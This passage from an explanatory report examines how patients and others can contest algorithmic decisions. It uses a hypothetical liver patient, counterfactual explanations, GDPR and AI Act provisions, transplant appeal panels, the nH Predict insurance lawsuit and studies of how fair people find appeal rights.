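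These are also cases that somebody noticed, and a journalist or surgeon might never have publicised a formula that treated a smaller or less organised group badly. The public accounts don't report how many people on either waiting list knew that a formula ranked them, so the number who complained is weak evidence of how many would have objected if they had known.

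## What a person needs in order to contest a decision

Contestability is the practical ability to question a decision, have it reviewed and get it changed. What a person needs for this depends on what they think went wrong. Sarah Meredith objected to the rule that ranked her. A patient whose hospital had entered the wrong blood result would need different information, and a phone call might be enough to fix the mistake.

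### Four kinds of challenge

| Challenge | What the person needs to know | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| The data were wrong | What the record says about her, and where each entry came from | Whoever keeps the record, usually her own hospital |
| The model misjudged her | Which facts the model uses, and what it leaves out that matters in her case | Specialists with the power to override the score |
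| The rule is unfair | Its objective, its effects on different groups, and the alternatives | The body that sets the rule, or a court if the rule breaks discrimination law |
| Nobody had the authority to make the rule | Who approved it, under what powers, and whether the software follows the approved version | A court, a regulator or the legislature |

Correcting a wrong entry is the least controversial remedy, because it gives the patient the place she should have had under the existing rule. Overriding a score requires somebody's judgment, and in a queue it moves another patient down. Changing a rule affects everyone and can take years, so a patient with months to live might win the argument for a change and still not benefit from it.

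People can challenge a rule's authority even if they don't object to the rule itself. Suppose a national committee approves a formula that counts ten years of benefit, but the contractor who writes the software counts five because the data cover only five years. Five years might be a defensible choice, but the contractor had no authority to make it.

Most explanations cover a single result, which is little help to someone who objects to the rule behind it. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, 2023) argues that people also need to know why an institution developed and deployed the system.

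### What a patient can do with a calculator

Anna is a hypothetical 34-year-old whose liver is failing. Her country offers each liver to the suitable patient with the highest estimated risk of dying within three months without a transplant. Livers that would suit her are currently going to people whose risk is above 40%. Her doctor tells her that her risk is 22%.

A patient who is told only that her risk of dying is 22% can't use that figure to contest the decision. It doesn't show whether the hospital entered her test results correctly or which results the model used. If she gets worse, that wouldn't prove the figure wrong, because 22 in 100 people with that risk die. The figure also doesn't explain why the service ranks people the way it does or who chose that method.

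Now suppose she can use an online calculator that runs the same formula.

| What Anna enters | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| The results in her laboratory letters | 33% |
| The same, but with bilirubin at 130 instead of 310 | 22% |
| Her laboratory results, with creatinine at 120 instead of 70 | 47% |
| Her laboratory results, with her age as 65 instead of 34 | 44% |

The official figure was 22%, so somebody must have entered something different from what is in the letters. Anna tries likely entry errors one at a time. When she swaps two digits in the level of bilirubin, a waste product that builds up when the liver fails, the calculator gives exactly 22%. She can now ask the hospital to check that entry.

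The correction isn't enough, because 33% is still below 40%. But Anna has lost a lot of muscle. The model estimates kidney function from creatinine, which comes from muscle, so someone with little muscle can have a normal result while her kidneys are failing. A more direct test shows that Anna's kidneys are working badly. She enters the creatinine level that a patient of ordinary build with the same kidney function would have, and her risk rises to 47%. This doesn't prove that her real risk is 47%, but it shows that the model's reliance on creatinine could decide whether she gets a liver. Her doctor can take this calculation and the test result to a panel of specialists, if there is one.

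If she changes her age, she sees that a 65-year-old with the same results would get the liver. That gives her a reason to question the rule, but older people may in fact die sooner while waiting, in which case the rule is working as intended. To argue that it is unfair, she would need to know why the service chose three months, how many livers each age group gets and what other rules would do. She also can't find out who approved the rule by changing the entries.

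### "Had this value been different"

A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have changed the result. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed using such explanations to help people understand and contest automated decisions without disclosing the whole model. A computer searches for the smallest change to the person's record that would produce the other result. For Anna, it looks for the record closest to hers that gives an estimated risk of at least 40%.

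The difficulty is in defining "closest", because there is no natural way to compare a year of age with a unit of bilirubin. After the hospital corrects Anna's record, all of these explanations are true:

- Had her bilirubin been 417 instead of 310, she would have been offered the liver.
- Had her creatinine been 97 instead of 70, she would have been offered the liver.
- Had she been 56 instead of 34, she would have been offered the liver.

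The explanation about creatinine could help her find the problem with her kidneys, and the one about age could lead her to question the rule. The one about bilirubin would probably give her nothing to contest, so a hospital that wanted fewer complaints could send only that one. Giving patients several explanations, or a calculator, makes it harder to hide the useful ones.

Someone who is refused a loan may be able to use a counterfactual as advice, for example by asking to borrow less. Anna can't use one this way, because she can't become 56 and doesn't want to become sicker. A letter telling her that she would have received a liver if her kidneys had been worse would be accurate but rather cruel.

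If the purpose is to let people contest decisions, explanations should include age and illness, which designers might leave out because people can't act on them. The explanation about age is useless to Anna as advice, but she would need it if she suspected age discrimination.

Counterfactuals have another limit when people compete for something scarce. Anna's result depends on who else is waiting, so 40% might be enough for one liver but too low for the next. An explanation she is given could become false within days, even if nothing about her changes.

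### What European law requires

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets people see the data an organisation holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions about them, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects.

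Article 22 has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. When it relies on a law, that law must provide suitable safeguards. An organisation can use health data in such decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

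In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), explained what counts as meaningful information. A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet found she wasn't creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

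The court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. It linked this right to Article 22, reasoning that people can't properly contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

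An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, the value it gave to each fact about her, and a list of scores calculated under the same rule over the surrounding year. She could have used other people's scores to check whether the explanation was true. Anna could use other patients' scores in a similar way, but those patients have a right to privacy. The CJEU ruled that a firm that wants to withhold trade secrets or other people's data must show them to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A country can't automatically exclude trade secrets from the right of access, as Austrian law generally did.

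CK had already won a final judgment in Austria in October 2019, but more than five years later she was still trying to enforce it. A liver patient could easily die in that time. The ruling also doesn't bind courts in the UK, which had left the EU.

### When a person makes the decision

Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so it generally doesn't apply if a doctor weighs a risk estimate with other evidence and makes her own decision. The boundary is less clear if she nearly always follows the score. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, the court held in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. A hospital therefore can't assume that it avoids Article 22 just because someone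 clicks "approve".

People keep the ordinary right to see and correct their data even when a human is involved in the decision. Anna could still get her bilirubin result corrected if a committee of surgeons made the final decision.

The EU's newer AI law, the AI Act, covers decisions that people make with the help of AI. Under *Article 86*, someone can ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must consider that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights.

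| | GDPR Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated ones | Those based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems |
| If a person decides | Usually don't apply, unless the person relies heavily on the score | Can still apply |
| Explanation | The procedure and principles actually applied | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Right to contest | Yes, if the decision rests on a contract or consent | None |

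Article 86 covers only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, apart from critical infrastructure. The list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health care, and systems for triaging emergency patients. AI in medical devices can be high-risk under a separate list, Annex I, which Article 86 doesn't mention. A patient therefore can't assume that Article 86 covers the software behind her prognosis. It is also debatable whether it would cover a formula that ranks people already eligible for a liver.

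Article 86's start date is confusing too. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, when most of the Act took effect. But in July 2026 the European Union published amendments that postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the main duties attached to them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date of these rules and duties for the uses in Annex III. The amendments didn't postpone Article 86, but an organisation could argue that no system officially counts as high-risk until December 2027.

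High-risk systems already in use before the new date fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Read literally, this would also exempt existing systems from Article 86. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* calls the lack of retroactive rules a structural gap in the law.

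A person also has to know that an AI system was used. The Act will require organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make decisions about them, but Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records a grace period for this duty. For now, someone might have a right to an explanation of a system even though no organisation has to tell her it was used.

### Who can ask for a review

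Legal rights to an explanation don't guarantee that anyone will reconsider a medical decision quickly. Appeal panels can reconsider decisions quickly, but existing liver transplant panels hear only certain complaints, brought by doctors.

The UK's National Appeals Panel decides who can join the liver waiting list as an exception. A transplant centre submits the case, and the other centres each have one vote. Approval takes four votes. Decisions normally take up to five working days, but when a patient may die within days, centres must respond within 12 hours.

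From 2011 to 2020, the panel received 149 appeals. It approved 128 and declined 19, and the other two were withdrawn. The approval rate of 86% is probably high because doctors are unlikely to send cases they expect to lose. The panel received only about 15 appeals a year, while 1,287 people joined the liver list in 2013.

Winning an appeal gets a patient onto the transplant list but doesn't raise her priority on it. Of the 118 adults whose appeals succeeded, 95 had a transplant. While waiting, ten of the others became too ill for one and two died. Anna is already on the list, so she would need the priority appeals proposed for the UK in 2025.

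In the United States, she could have her priority reconsidered. Liver patients there get a medical urgency score based on their test results. If a transplant programme thinks the score understates how urgently a patient needs a liver, it can ask the National Liver Review Board for a higher one, called an exception score. *Further Enhancements to the National Liver Review Board*, a proposal from the American transplant network (OPTN), explains that a programme whose request is refused can appeal to nine randomly chosen board members, who meet by conference call.

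OPTN's *Ongoing Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses* describes standardised exceptions, which the system approves automatically, without a review, if a patient meets written criteria. This is sensible because once specialists know that a score is inaccurate for people with a particular condition, later patients with that condition shouldn't have to depend on a doctor who is good at writing appeals.

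In both countries the hospital makes the request, so a patient first has to persuade her own doctors. They need to understand the score well enough to see what is wrong with it, and Meredith's doctors didn't understand it that well.

### nH Predict and the people who don't appeal

In November 2023, the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, over a tool called nH Predict. The tool estimates how long a patient leaving hospital will need care, for example in a nursing home, by comparing them with earlier patients. The families alleged that the company used these estimates to stop paying for care that doctors considered necessary, and that it knew the tool was usually wrong. UnitedHealth denied using the tool to decide what it would cover.

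In February 2025, a federal judge allowed the families' claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith to go ahead and dismissed the others. He did not rule on whether the families' allegations were true. A Senate subcommittee had separately found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, but this finding doesn't establish that nH Predict caused the increase.

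The families also alleged that more than 90% of refusals were reversed when patients appealed, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. Even if both figures are right, they don't show that the tool is wrong 90% of the time. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and only two people appeal. If both have strong cases and win, the reversal rate is 100%, although only 10% of the refusals were wrong.

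Better data come from KFF, an American health research organisation. It found that in 2023, people appealed against 11.7% of private Medicare insurers' refusals to approve care in advance. The insurers reversed their decisions, at least in part, in 81.7% of those appeals. People therefore contested about 12 of every 100 refusals and at least partly won about 10. Nobody knows how many of the other 88 refusals were wrong. An insurer or regulator could find out by reviewing a random sample of them.

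These figures cover all advance requests, with or without AI, so they don't measure how often people challenge algorithms. But they show that most refusals go unexamined despite the right to appeal. A patient who has just left hospital may be too ill to appeal, or may assume the insurer knows the rules better than she does.

Practical help might change this. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports that people wanted help from others in making sense of a decision, support in contesting it, and clarity about who was responsible. A leaflet about the right to appeal would provide little of this.

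### Whether a right to appeal makes decisions seem fairer

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023), 267 people read about an invented process for approving holiday or home loans. The descriptions varied in whether they included explanations, human oversight and a right to contest the decision. Explanations made the information people received seem fairer, and the right to contest made the process seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect on either, and it may have made the process seem less consistent and more biased. Even with a right to contest the decision, some people felt they had little voice or influence over the result.

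Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, compared similar features with accuracy. They asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between two imaginary hiring systems, eight times each. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that people chose a system.

| Feature | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A human decides after suggestions from the AI, instead of the AI alone | 28.7 |
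| The AI screens applicants and a human decides among the rest, instead of the AI alone | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| A human will review a rejection on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| A meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent check for bias | 6.8 |

Human involvement mattered far more here than in the loan experiment, perhaps because the human made the decision instead of supervising the AI.

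Surprisingly, job seekers valued the right to a review about the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10 or 30 of every 100 qualified applicants, even though three times as many people could benefit from a review at the higher error rate. They may have valued it as a sign of respect, as the researchers suggest, or doubted that a company with such a bad system would review its decisions properly. The results are consistent with both explanations.

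Either way, an institution could make its decisions more acceptable by offering an appeal that corrects few mistakes. The job seekers learned only that a review was available, not how long it took or how often it succeeded. They could also apply elsewhere if they disliked a system, which a liver patient usually can't do.

People compared the hiring systems side by side, which may have made the differences more noticeable. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) found in three experiments that the style of an explanation affected how fair a decision seemed mainly when people saw several styles, which patients seldom do.

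Researchers can also test whether information helps people argue. In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues asked 235 AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public to write an email supporting or opposing a proposed AI system. Some worked from a full report on the system's likely effects, and others from a short card that described its purpose, benefits and risks in plain language. In all three groups, people with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. A card like this could help patients object to an allocation rule before a health service adopts it, but it wouldn't help Anna find the swapped digits in her record.
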